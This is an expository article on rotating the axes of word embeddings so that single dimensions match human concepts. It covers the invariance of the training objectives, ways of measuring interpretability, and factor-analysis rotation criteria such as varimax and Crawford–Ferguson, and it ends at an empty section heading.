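# Rotating word embeddings so that single dimensions match human concepts, and what this does to accuracy

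## Why the axes of a word embedding carry no fixed meaning

A word embedding is a table of numbers in which each row is the vector for one word and each column is one dimension, or axis. Most embeddings have between 50 and 1,000 dimensions. A computer fills in the table by processing large amounts of text, giving similar rows to words that appear in similar contexts, so "italy" is close to "france" and far from "receptor". Other programs use the rows as input for tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable.

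Word vectors are useful, but their individual dimensions are hard to interpret. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, trained a 300-dimensional embedding on the English Wikipedia, picked a few dimensions at random and listed the five words with the highest values in each. One dimension gave mining, footballer, population, laps and settled. Another gave density, census, fourier, editor and photos. Only a few of the 300 made sense to them, such as one that had two, three and four near the top. Several groups have therefore tried rotating the axes of trained embeddings until single dimensions match concepts that a person would recognise. This is possible because training determines where words lie relative to one another but not the direction of the axes.

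### Comparing two words

The basic operation on two vectors is the dot product: multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results. For (3, 3) and (4, 2) it is 3×4 + 3×2 = 18. The length of a vector, written ‖u‖, is the square root of its dot product with itself. Long vectors tend to produce large dot products, so people who compare words usually divide the lengths out. This gives the cosine similarity:

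cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 3) and (4, 2) it is 18 / (4.24 × 4.47), or about 0.95. Bouhsine (2026) notes in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the squared distance between vectors of length 1 equals 2(1 − cosine), so for such vectors a word has the same nearest neighbours by either measure.

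Many uses of word embeddings need only the cosines between vectors. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) subtracted the vector of "Spain" from that of "Madrid", added that of "France", and found that the nearest word was "Paris". Such calculations use whole rows, so they work equally well whether or not any single column means something.

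### What training fixes and what it leaves open

That paper also helped to make skip-gram, part of the word2vec software, the best-known way to train an embedding. Skip-gram gives every word two vectors: a word vector w for its appearances as the word under consideration, and a context vector c for its appearances as somebody else's neighbour. At each position in the text, training tries to increase the quantity

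log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·c₁) + … + log σ(−w·cₖ),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here c is the vector of a word that appears nearby, and c₁ to cₖ are the vectors of k words drawn at random (two to five are enough for large texts). The sum grows when w has a large dot product with the vectors of its true neighbours and a small or negative one with those of the random words.

Nothing enters this formula except dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Stack the word vectors as the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors as the rows of a matrix C. The product WCᵀ then contains every such dot product, and the training objective depends on W and C only through it. Now take any invertible square matrix S, replace W with WS, and replace C with C(S⁻¹)ᵀ:

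(WS)(C(S⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W S S⁻¹ Cᵀ = WCᵀ

Every dot product between a word and a context is unchanged, so the new pair of matrices is exactly as good a solution as the old one. Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018) prove this in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* and note that the proof also applies to other popular embedding models. Zobnin (2017) builds on the same fact in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*. He mistakenly omits the transpose from the second substitution, printing it as CS⁻¹, but his argument holds once the transpose is restored.

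This freedom depends little on the details of skip-gram. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) treat skip-gram, GloVe and latent semantic analysis as versions of one problem, which is to find two thin matrices whose product approximates a large table of text statistics. Levy and Goldberg identified skip-gram's table in 2014. As *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) recounts, the objective is optimal when w·c equals PMI(w, c) − log k, assuming the vectors have enough dimensions to match the table exactly. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For GloVe, the table holds logarithms of co-occurrence counts, according to Yin and Shen (2018) in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*. In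 each case the text determines the table but not how to split it into two factors, just as 12 can be written as 3×4 or 2×6.

For an embedding with 300 dimensions, S has 300 × 300 entries, so there are 90,000 numbers that the training text does not determine. In *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure uncertainty by averaging over many plausible embeddings. Every vector would have averaged to zero, because an embedding fits the text equally well with all its signs flipped. They made the solution unique by fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions before sampling. Any linearly independent set works, and their choice of words made no difference to the results. But the axes then depend on an arbitrary choice of vectors, so this method does not give them meaning.

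Zobnin trained fastText, a close relative of skip-gram, twice on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings. For each column, he collected the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. Even after he paired each column of the first model with its best match in the second, the raw columns had few of these words in common. A label given to column 17 after the first training would therefore not be reliable for column 17 after the second. He also shows that if two trainings produce nearly the same cosines between words, one embedding table must be very nearly a rotation of the other.

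### Why rotations are the harmless changes

Most users discard the context vectors after training and compare word vectors with one another, so the choice of S matters a great deal to them. In an example from Mu and colleagues, two words start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. One permitted choice of S moves them to (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), where their cosine is 0.99. The training objective has the same value in both cases, although the two words are unrelated in the first and close to synonyms in the second.

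Rotations do no such damage. A rotation, or orthogonal transformation, is a change of axes by a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. (The definition lets in reflections as well.) For a square matrix this also means QQᵀ = I, and so for any two word vectors u and v, written as rows,

(uQ)·(vQ) = u Q Qᵀ vᵀ = u vᵀ = u·v.

Lengths, distances and angles are all computed from dot products, so they don't change either. Carrington and colleagues show that the only other change that preserves every cosine is multiplying the whole table by a single number.

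Carrington and colleagues also measured how much the other changes matter. They used WordSim-353, a list of word pairs that people have scored for similarity, and computed the rank correlation between those scores and the cosines of the word vectors. When they stretched and shrank the columns of a GloVe embedding at random, the correlation varied widely and usually fell below its starting value. When they searched for the best stretching, it rose from 0.601 to 0.679 for GloVe and from 0.700 to 0.797 for a word2vec embedding. None of this stretching changed how well the embeddings fit their training text. The gains are overstated, as they warn, because the search used the same word pairs as the test.

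Several changes to training narrow the allowed transformations from all invertible matrices to rotations. Mu and colleagues penalize the squared entries of W and C, and prove that the remaining equally good solutions of that form differ only by an orthogonal matrix. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) compares penalizing the two matrices separately with penalizing their product, using simple models of the kind that recommend films. Separate penalties leave only rotations free, while a penalty on the product also allows each dimension to be rescaled arbitrarily. With as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

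Bouhsine wrote his paper as a reply. He accepts the mathematics but argues that the problem lies in the training, because if the vectors must have length 1 throughout, the dimensions can no longer be rescaled freely. He also notes that no direction on a sphere is privileged. Penalties and length constraints can make cosines trustworthy, but neither determines a set of axes. Yrjänäinen and colleagues write that after such a penalty "any orientation of the embeddings is valid".

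### Four words on two axes

Words for two countries and two offices, with invented coordinates x and y, illustrate what rotating the axes can achieve. The words come from a figure in Park and colleagues, who show the same effect in a real embedding. The new axes are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2.

| Word | Old axis 1 (x) | Old axis 2 (y) | New axis 1 | New axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| italy | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
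| china | 4 | 2 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| minister | 3 | −3 | 0 | 4.24 |
| chairman | 2 | −4 | −1.41 | 4.24 |

On the old first axis, china comes top, italy ties with minister, and chairman comes last, an order that matches no clear concept. The old second axis separates the countries from the offices by sign, but every word has a sizeable value on both axes, so neither axis is specific to one group. On the new first axis, both countries score 4.24 and both offices score zero or less. The new second axis ranks both offices above both countries, so one could fairly label the new axes "country" and "office".

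The relations between the words are unchanged. The dot product of italy and china was 3×4 + 3×2 = 18 and is now 4.24×4.24 + 0×1.41 = 18. The cosine of italy and minister is still 0. Strictly, this change of axes is a reflection, since it also swaps left and right, but the argument only requires QᵀQ = I, which holds here.

### Orthogonal, oblique and whitening transformations

Two other changes of axes in the literature look similar but lack this guarantee. One is oblique rotation, which comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists use to find a few underlying traits behind many questionnaire answers. Each new axis keeps length 1, but the axes no longer have to be at right angles. In the example, one could run the first axis through italy and the second through chairman, about 108 degrees apart. Italy then has coordinates (4.24, 0) and chairman (0, 4.47), so each word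 has only one nonzero coordinate. But the dot product of those coordinates is 0, and the original was −6. One can recover the −6 by using the angle between the axes, but a program that receives only the new coordinates as a vector will treat the two words as unrelated.

Whitening goes further and rescales the data so that every dimension has variance 1 and no two dimensions are correlated. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes it as multiplication by Σ^(−1/2), where the covariance matrix Σ records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose the words have variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, so the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Whitened data remain whitened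 after any rotation, so whitening alone does not determine the axes either.

Cosines can shift like this even when a model's output stays the same. Cain took a small network that recognises handwritten digits, applied an invertible change of axes to its internal vectors and undid the change in the next layer. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two internal vectors moved by 0.13 on average. Cain reports that roughly 28% of nearest neighbours changed. This figure comes from an overlap of 0.72, which is the number of neighbours that two lists of ten share, divided by the number that appear in either list. At that overlap, one or two of the ten neighbours were replaced, so the 28% overstates the effect, though a search engine built on those neighbours would still return different results.

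### Two questions

Every orientation fits the training objective equally well, so we can choose one that people can read, if it exists. The algebra doesn't guarantee that it does, because rotated axes would be as valid as the original ones even if every possible axis were a jumble. The first question is therefore whether rotation makes the axes of real embeddings meaningful, in hundreds of dimensions rather than two, and by a stricter test than a glance at the top words.

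Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, list rotation among the post-hoc methods, which explain a model after it has been trained, and write that such methods are guaranteed not to affect the model's performance. The one-line proof above confirms this for orthogonal rotations in any task that uses only dot products or cosines. It does not cover oblique rotation, whitening, or programs that handle the coordinates one at a time, as some classifiers do. In those cases, someone has to run the task and measure the accuracy.

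## How the interpretability of one dimension is measured

A list of a dimension's top words is weak evidence that the dimension means something, because someone looking for a theme can find one in almost any five words. The standard remedy, the word intrusion test, comes from work on topic models, which are programs that find themes in a collection of documents and give every word a probability under each theme. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took the five most probable words of a theme, added a sixth from elsewhere, shuffled them and asked people which word did not belong. Most people pick apple from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess when given car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire.

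Chang and colleagues drew the intruder at random from words with a low probability in the theme being tested, so that it was unlikely to belong there. It also had to have a high probability in another theme, because a rare word would stand out for its rarity. Eight paid workers answered each question, and the theme's score was the share of them who found the intruder. Guessing among six words gives about 17%. In one low-scoring theme, made up mostly of political words, seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" over the intruder, although the topic model had put "taxis" in the theme.

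Their main finding was that the type of topic model that usually predicted unseen text best produced the themes that people found least coherent. A model's success at its own task is therefore poor evidence that people can interpret its parts.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied the test to word embeddings in 2012, using the top words of a dimension instead of the top words of a theme. Dimensions complicate the test because they have a positive and a negative end, either of which may be the readable one, whereas the probabilities of words in a theme are never negative.

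### The distance ratio

Park and colleagues had 16 rotated embeddings to score, along with the two originals and four sparse embeddings with 3,000 dimensions each. They called human judging "impractical" on this scale and used a calculation instead, which they adapted from a 2016 paper by Sun and colleagues. For each dimension it runs as follows:

1. Take the five words with the highest values.
2. Pick a random intruder from the lower half of this dimension that is also in the top 10% of some other dimension.
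3. Compute the cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), for each of the ten pairs of top words, and call the average D_intra.
4. Compute the distance from the intruder to each of the five top words, and call the average D_inter.
5. Divide: distance ratio = D_inter / D_intra.

They did this three times for each dimension and averaged the results, then averaged over all dimensions.

Suppose, using invented distances, that the top words are italy, france, china, germany and russia, which are 0.4 apart on average, and that the intruder "neurons" is on average 0.8 away from them. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. For a jumble such as mining, footballer, population, laps and settled, the intruder may be no farther from the five words than they are from each other, say 0.8 in both cases, which gives a ratio of 1. A ratio near 1 therefore means that the top words have no detectable coherence. In Park and colleagues'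 test, the original skip-gram embedding averaged 1.26 and the best rotation averaged 1.60.

### Five words, compared by their own coordinates

The calculation uses only the top five words of each dimension. With 300 dimensions, that is at most 1,500 words from a vocabulary of 306,491, less than half a percent. A dimension with five countries at the top and unrelated words after that would score as well as one whose top two hundred words are all countries. Park and colleagues report similar results with longer lists, which slightly reduces this concern.

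The choice of which end of a dimension to score matters more. The figure of 1.60 comes from scoring the positive end of every dimension. Scoring whichever end had the larger values raised the figure for the same rotated embedding to 2.44, although no axis had moved. The two ends of a dimension were seldom both coherent, and the rank correlation between their ratios was −0.73. Ratios from the two versions of the measure are therefore not comparable.

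The measure is also partly circular, because the values that select the top words also enter the distances between them. If two vectors of length 1 both have the value 0.9 on an axis, that axis alone contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to their dot product. The squares of the remaining coordinates add up to only 0.19 in each vector, so those coordinates can subtract at most 0.19. The cosine is therefore at least 0.62, whatever the two words mean. This minimum does not apply to the cosine between a top word and an intruder from the lower half of the axis.

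Real values are much smaller than 0.9 (the typical size in a 300-dimensional vector of length 1 is about 0.06), and the effect shrinks with them. In their best rotation, Park and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the size of the top words' values and the distance ratio, and they inferred that larger values mean a more interpretable dimension. But some of that correlation comes from arithmetic, which makes it weaker evidence for their conclusion.

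The original embedding goes through the same selection, so a higher ratio after rotation reflects a real change, with the top words now closer together relative to their distance from the intruder. But people may not see those words as belonging together. On SimLex-999, a list of scored word pairs like WordSim-353, the cosines from this skip-gram embedding had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the human scores.

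Park and colleagues do not state which embedding they used to compute the distances. The choice makes no difference for orthogonal rotations, which preserve cosines, but it does for oblique rotations and sparse vectors. In the four-word example from the previous section, with italy and china as the top words and chairman as the intruder, the distance ratio is about 23 in the original coordinates and about 18 in the oblique ones, although the same two countries still score highest on the axis. In Park and colleagues' results, every orthogonal rotation scored higher than its oblique counterpart. If they measured each embedding in its own coordinates, the gap may be due as much to the change in distances as to the quality of the axes. Measuring every distance in one fixed embedding, ideally one that is not part of the comparison, would rule out this explanation.

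### Did people judge the rotated dimensions?

Park and colleagues used a distance ratio instead of human judges in their word intrusion test, although a reader of Madsen and colleagues' survey could think that people did the judging. Madsen and colleagues call an evaluation "human-grounded" if it checks whether explanations are useful to people, and they write that Park and colleagues "validate this method to be human-grounded by using the word intrusion test". In the next paragraph, Madsen and colleagues object that the distance ratio replaced the human judges, and that distance is directly related to how Park and colleagues chose the top words. Shortly afterwards they add that replacing people with an algorithm "largely invalidates the test".

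The survey describes the experiment accurately but labels it incorrectly. Park and colleagues never claimed to have used human judges.

Human judging may have been practical. The 22 embeddings have 17,400 dimensions in total, and Chang and colleagues paid each worker 7 to 15 cents for ten questions. At those low rates, having eight workers judge each dimension once would have cost roughly $1,000 to $2,100 before fees. Comparing only the original skip-gram embedding with its best rotation would have needed 600 questions.

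### A total that no rotation can change

Zobnin wanted a score that he could study algebraically. He scales all word vectors to length 1. For dimension k, he takes every pair of words i and j, multiplies their two values on that dimension by the dot product of their vectors, and adds up the results:

interpₖ = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)

The sum is large when similar words have similar values on the dimension. The dot products Wᵢ·Wⱼ are the entries of WWᵀ, so the score is the k-th diagonal entry of WᵀWWᵀW = M², where M = WᵀW.

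A rotation replaces W with WQ, and so replaces M with QᵀMQ. Its square is QᵀMQQᵀMQ = QᵀM²Q, because QQᵀ = I. The total over all dimensions is the sum of the diagonal entries, known as the trace, and the trace of a product does not change when one moves the first factor to the end:

tr(QᵀM²Q) = tr(M²QQᵀ) = tr(M²)

The total is therefore the same for every rotation, and one dimension can gain only what the others lose.

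If four words are at (1, 0) and one is at (0, 1), then M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the two axes score 16 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each a score of 8.5, so the total is still 17.

In general, the score of an axis in direction q is qᵀM²q. Zobnin writes (qᵀMq)², which is correct only if q is an eigenvector of M, a direction that M stretches without turning. For the axes at 45 degrees, his formula gives 6.25 each, so the total appears to drop to 12.5. His argument still holds because he uses the formula only to find the best single direction, which is an eigenvector where both formulas reach their maximum.

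The proof applies only to Zobnin's score, so rotation may still make an embedding more interpretable on average by other measures. For example, an embedding might have ten words, with five countries at (1, 0) and five offices at (0, 1). The top five words on the first axis are the countries, and the top five on the second are the offices. After a rotation of 45 degrees, all ten words tie on one of the new axes, so its top five are a chance mixture. A person would notice the difference at once, but Zobnin's score stays the same because M is 5 times the identity matrix, which gives every axis a score of 25 in any direction.

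The distance ratio can detect such a difference because it ranks the words and then keeps only five. A rotation changes the rankings, and a gain on one dimension need not cause a loss on another. Zobnin's experiments used only the 50 highest and 50 lowest words of each dimension, and his proof does not cover that version of the score. He left a comparison with human judgements to later work.

### Scores from lists of categories

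Another approach is to judge dimensions against word lists that people have compiled. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, used SEMCAT, a collection of 110 categories. For a given dimension and category, they choose a number n, look at the 5n words with the highest values, count how many belong to the category, divide by n and multiply by 100. With n = 5, three sports among the top 25 words give a score of 60. The dimension receives its best result over all categories, both ends and all values of n from a set minimum up to the size of the category. (As printed, the formula can exceed 100, since more than five of those 25 words may belong to a large category.)

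This avoids the circularity of the distance ratio, but the results depend on the minimum for n. Şenel and colleagues trained a version of GloVe with an extra term that pushes words from 300 thesaurus groups towards high values on 300 assigned dimensions. They compared it with a crude method that projected ordinary GloVe vectors onto the average vector of each group. With a minimum of 5, the two scored almost the same, at 65.2 and 65.0. With a minimum of 10, the crude method led by 54.0 to 45.9, even though it had badly damaged the embedding's performance on analogies.

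Five people also took an intrusion test, each answering 600 questions in random order, one for each of the 300 dimensions of the original GloVe and the 300 of the new version. Each question had five words, so guessing would give 20%. On average, participants found the intruder in 28% of the questions for the original and 71% for the new version. The category score also rose, from 29 to 65. This is encouraging, but comparing only two embeddings cannot show whether the category score matches human judgments of individual dimensions. Participants also differed a good deal, with one finding 170 intruders in the 300 questions about the new version and another finding 242.

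These dimensions got their meaning from training. Şenel and colleagues computed the category score for one of Park and colleagues' rotations but did not include that rotation in the questions they asked people.

### Language models as judges

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, asked people about the axes produced by independent component analysis (ICA), which whitens an embedding and then rotates it. Each question showed four words from the extreme end of a dimension and one intruder. Their word2vec embedding had 512 dimensions, and they tested both ends of each, which made 1,024 questions for the original axes and 1,024 for the rotated ones. Three annotators answered them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were later given a similar test, GPT-4 on a limited number of examples.

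| Judge | Intruders found, original axes | Intruders found, after ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Three people (average) | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 51% |

All three people picked the planted word in 90 questions about the original axes and 190 about the new ones. On the original axes, they agreed on a wrong word more often, in 120 questions. The percentages look modest partly because most components are readable at only one end. If people recognised every planted word at the readable ends and guessed at the other ends, they would score about 60%.

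The top words of one of the new components were the surnames of famous people called David. A person can recognize this pattern, but a list of general categories is unlikely to include it, so a score like that of Şenel and colleagues would probably miss it.

GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, regardless of the words. Musil and Mareček therefore asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and counted a success if at least three answers were right. This makes the percentages for people and models hard to compare, because a single random guess is right 20% of the time, but five independent guesses include at least three right answers only about 6% of the time. Both the human and the model results show that ICA improved the axes. To replace human judges, models would also need to identify the same axes as readable, but Musil and Mareček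 do not report whether they did.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured the interpretability of sparse autoencoder latents rather than word embedding dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called latents, from a long list it has learned. For each latent, they showed a judge four short passages that activate it and one that does not, and the judge had to find the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges themselves, which is a weakness, and covered 56 latents from a small language model.

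They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its accuracy on each latent correlated with theirs at 0.84. On a smaller set of 40 latents, with only three to five questions each, the two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

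Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that needs less computation and resembles the distance ratio. They used a small embedding model to turn the passages into vectors, then checked whether passages that activate a latent lie closer to one another than to other passages. This score correlated with the human results at only 0.48. They suspect that the embedding model responded to whole passages rather than to the few highlighted words that mattered, a problem that would not arise with single words. So 0.48 is not an estimate for the distance ratio, but it shows that a distance-based score can agree only loosely with human judgement even when a language model's scores agree well.

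In their experiment, they sampled passages from every level of activation, and human accuracy was 78% at the highest level and 65% overall. If word embeddings behave similarly, testing only a dimension's top four or five words, as is often done, will make it look more coherent than it is over its full range.

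## Rotations from factor analysis

Psychologists were choosing among equally good sets of axes long before word embeddings existed. In factor analysis of a questionnaire, they use a table with one row for each question and one column for each factor, a trait that may influence several of the answers. The entries, called loadings, measure how closely the answers to a question follow a factor. The factors serve as axes, and rotating them changes the loadings but not how well they fit the answers, so someone has to choose which axes to use.

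Park and colleagues reproduce an example from a questionnaire about engineering, with these loadings before and after rotation:

| Question | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared to define a problem | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Felt prepared to think up solutions | 0.78 | −0.39 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Felt prepared to plan a solution in detail | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
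| Finds many engineering topics interesting | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Finds solving engineering problems interesting | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Finds engineering fascinating | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Before rotation, all six questions load heavily on factor 1, and the two groups of questions differ only in the sign of their loadings on factor 2. After rotation, the factors are easy to identify as problem solving and interest in engineering. A word embedding is laid out the same way, with words in place of questions and dimensions in place of factors.

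Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) introduced latent semantic analysis, an ancestor of word embeddings, in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*. They compressed a table of words and documents into 50 to 100 factors and described the result in the language of factor analysis. They knew about rotation but chose not to use it, and they wrote that "we make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors". They wanted to find documents that match a query, which takes only cosines.

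### Simple structure

Charles Spearman's early theory of mental tests allowed for only one factor common to all the tests, which left no axes to choose. L. L. Thurstone dropped that restriction in his address *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), and with several factors he needed a rule for placing the axes. His answer was simple structure, a pattern with many zeros spread sensibly over the table. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, lists the five rules that Thurstone had arrived at by 1947 for a table with m columns:

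- Each row has at least one zero.
- Each column has at least m zeros.
- For every pair of columns, several rows have a zero in one column but not in the other.
- If m is at least 4, every pair of columns has several rows with zeros in both.
- For every pair of columns, only a few rows have nonzero values in both.

In an embedding, this would mean that a dimension about painting is close to zero for "ohio" and "receptor", and that "ohio" has large values on only a few dimensions. Exact zeros are too much to expect, so small values are enough in practice.

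Psychologists first rotated their tables by hand. This could take months, according to Browne, but it let them use what they knew about the tests at every step. In 1953 and 1954, four researchers independently proposed formulas that led to the same rotation, now known as quartimax, and the work moved to computers. A program needs only the numbers in the table and a formula for how complex the pattern is. Using a program is the only practical way to rotate embeddings for 306,491 words, but the formula contains nothing about what the words mean.

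### The Crawford–Ferguson criterion

The formula that Park and colleagues used comes from Crawford and Ferguson (1970), in *A General Rotation Criterion and Its Use in Orthogonal Rotation*. Let λᵢⱼ be the value of word i on dimension j after rotation, for p words and m dimensions. The best rotation is the one that minimizes

f = (1 − κ) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ₗ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ² + κ · Σⱼ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢⱼ² λₖⱼ²

The part multiplied by 1 − κ, where κ is a weight between 0 and 1, is the row complexity. It squares the values in each word's row, multiplies each pair of squares, and sums the products over all words. A word with large values on two dimensions adds a lot to the sum, while a word with only one nonzero value adds nothing. The part multiplied by κ is the column complexity. It does the same for pairs of words on each dimension, so it is small when few words have large values on the same dimension. The Crawford–Ferguson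 family is a set of formulas, one for each κ, and each leads to its own rotation, although Madsen and colleagues call it a class of rotation matrices.

Neither part works well alone. Row complexity is zero if every word has its whole value in the first column, although such a table distinguishes nothing, so minimizing row complexity alone tends to produce a general factor, a single dimension on which almost everything scores high. Crawford and Ferguson saw this when they rotated four factors from 24 psychological tests. Under quartimax, which ignores column complexity, the squared loadings summed to 6.25 on the largest factor and 2.06, 1.76 and 1.32 on the others. Under varimax, which gives column complexity a little weight, the sums were 3.50, 3.08, 2.44 and 2.36. Minimizing column complexity alone spreads the variance over all the factors, however many there are, so the result depends heavily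 on choosing the right number of factors.

Four values of κ have names. The last column below gives the weight of the column part relative to the row part when all entries of the table are the same size.

| Name | κ | κ for 306,491 words and 300 dimensions | Weight of columns relative to rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Varimax | 1/p | 0.0000033 | 1/299 |
| Parsimax | (m − 1)/(p + m − 2) | 0.00097 | 1 |
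| Factor parsimony | 1 | 1 | columns only |

The κ for parsimax looks tiny, but an embedding has about a thousand times as many words as dimensions, so the column part contains about a thousand times as many products. A κ of 0.00097 makes up for this exactly. (Park and colleagues print 0.0001 for parsimax, which does not follow from their own formula. If they really used that value, the column part had only a tenth of its intended weight.)

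For orthogonal rotations, a little algebra explains two of the names. Square each word's sum of squares and add up the results to get H. Do the same with the columns to get V. Let U be the sum of the fourth powers of all entries. The row part is then H − U and the column part is V − U, so

f = (1 − κ)H + κV − U.

Rotation preserves the length of each word's vector, and therefore its sum of squares, so H is constant and minimizing f is the same as maximizing U − κV. When κ = 0, only U, the sum of fourth powers, remains, which is why this criterion is called "quartimax". When κ = 1/p, the expression becomes U − V/p, which is p times the variance of the squared values within a column, summed over all columns. *The varimax criterion for analytic rotation in factor analysis* (Kaiser, 1958) proposed maximizing this quantity. A column's variance is high when a few of its squared values are large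 and most are close to zero.

### Quartimax on the four words

The four invented words from the first section can illustrate this. With two dimensions, a word at (x, y) adds 2x²y² to the row complexity, because the sum counts the pair of dimensions in both orders. The word italy, at (3, 3), adds 2 × 9 × 9 = 162.

| Word | Original axes | Adds | After 45° | Adds | After 34.7° | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
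| italy | (3, 3) | 162 | (4.24, 0) | 0 | (4.17, −0.76) | 20 |
| china | (4, 2) | 128 | (4.24, 1.41) | 72 | (4.43, 0.63) | 16 |
| minister | (3, −3) | 162 | (0, 4.24) | 0 | (0.76, 4.17) | 20 |
| chairman | (2, −4) | 128 | (−1.41, 4.24) | 72 | (−0.63, 4.43) | 16 |
| Total | | 580 | | 144 | | 72 |

The 45-degree turn that gave the "country" and "office" axes earlier lowers the total from 580 to 144, but the minimum, about 72, lies near 34.7 degrees. There the country axis runs between italy and china, about one degree from the middle, and the office axis does the same between minister and chairman. Two words had an exact zero at 45 degrees, and none does at the minimum. The total is still lower because the formula multiplies squares, so four small leftovers add less to it than two medium ones.

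All four named criteria give these axes in this example. The squares in each column add up to 38 whichever way the axes point, so V never changes and κ has no effect. In a real embedding these sums can become very unequal, and then the choice of κ matters.

### Gradient projection

In two dimensions, one can simply try every angle. In 300 dimensions, a rotation has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 independent angles, so Park and colleagues used gradient projection, an algorithm they take from Jennrich (2001), in *A simple general procedure for orthogonal rotation*. In outline, it works like this:

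1. Start with some orthogonal matrix Q, such as the identity matrix, which leaves the axes where they are.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the entries of Q increase f fastest.
3. Move Q a step in the opposite direction. The result is usually no longer orthogonal.
4. Replace it with the nearest orthogonal matrix. This is the projection.
5. If f has not fallen enough, try a shorter step. Otherwise repeat from step 2 until f stops falling.

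Very long steps also work for quartimax. In the four-word example, they turn the axes to 12.5 degrees, then to 27.4, 33.4 and 34.5, while the total falls from 580 to 356, 108, 73 and 72. With many dimensions, there may be several rotations where no small turn lowers f further. The algorithm stops at whichever one it reaches, so a different starting point can give different axes.

The same approach works for oblique rotation, where the angles between axes are free and there are 89,700 numbers to choose instead of 44,850. Browne notes that this generally allows a lower value of f. Some earlier oblique methods could produce factors whose correlation approached 1, but the Crawford–Ferguson criteria avoid this.

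### Why a formula without meanings might find concepts

Park and colleagues offer only the intuition that simple structure should make dimensions readable because a few large values in each row and column are easier to interpret. Spearman and others had objected that the choice of rotation was arbitrary, since every rotation fits the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng (2022) disagree, arguing that varimax makes factors easier to read because it performs statistical inference, estimating the axes that generated the data under a broad class of models. These include a variant of latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model.

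Rotating the axes to maximize the sum of fourth powers can plausibly recover the properties underlying the words. Suppose each word has only a few properties, and one word has a value of 4 on one property and 0 on another. On the true axes, which match the properties, its fourth powers add up to 256. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the word moves to (2.83, 2.83) and the sum drops to 128. When most words are like this, the sum is highest close to the true axes. If the words are instead spread equally in all directions, the sum is much the same everywhere, and the axes the rotation program returns are arbitrary. Whether this argument applies to a trained embedding depends on which case the embedding resembles.

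The standard formulas can also miss good axes that exist. Thurstone invented 30 boxes, computed 26 quantities from three basic measurements of each, and ran a factor analysis on the results. He could recover the three measurements by rotating by hand, because he knew what he was looking for. Varimax and the oblique version of quartimax both fail on these data. Browne's explanation is that the row part of the formula is lowest when every row has just one nonzero value, but only three of the 26 quantities depend on a single measurement.

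Words seem closer to the boxes than to the engineering questionnaire. "Italy" is a country, a place in Europe and a noun, so it should have values on more than one of those dimensions. Thurstone's first rule allows this, because it requires only that each row have at least one zero. Browne describes a formula called geomin that follows this rule more closely. Park and colleagues mention geomin but did not try it, so their results do not show the best that rotation can do.

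### Sixteen rotated embeddings

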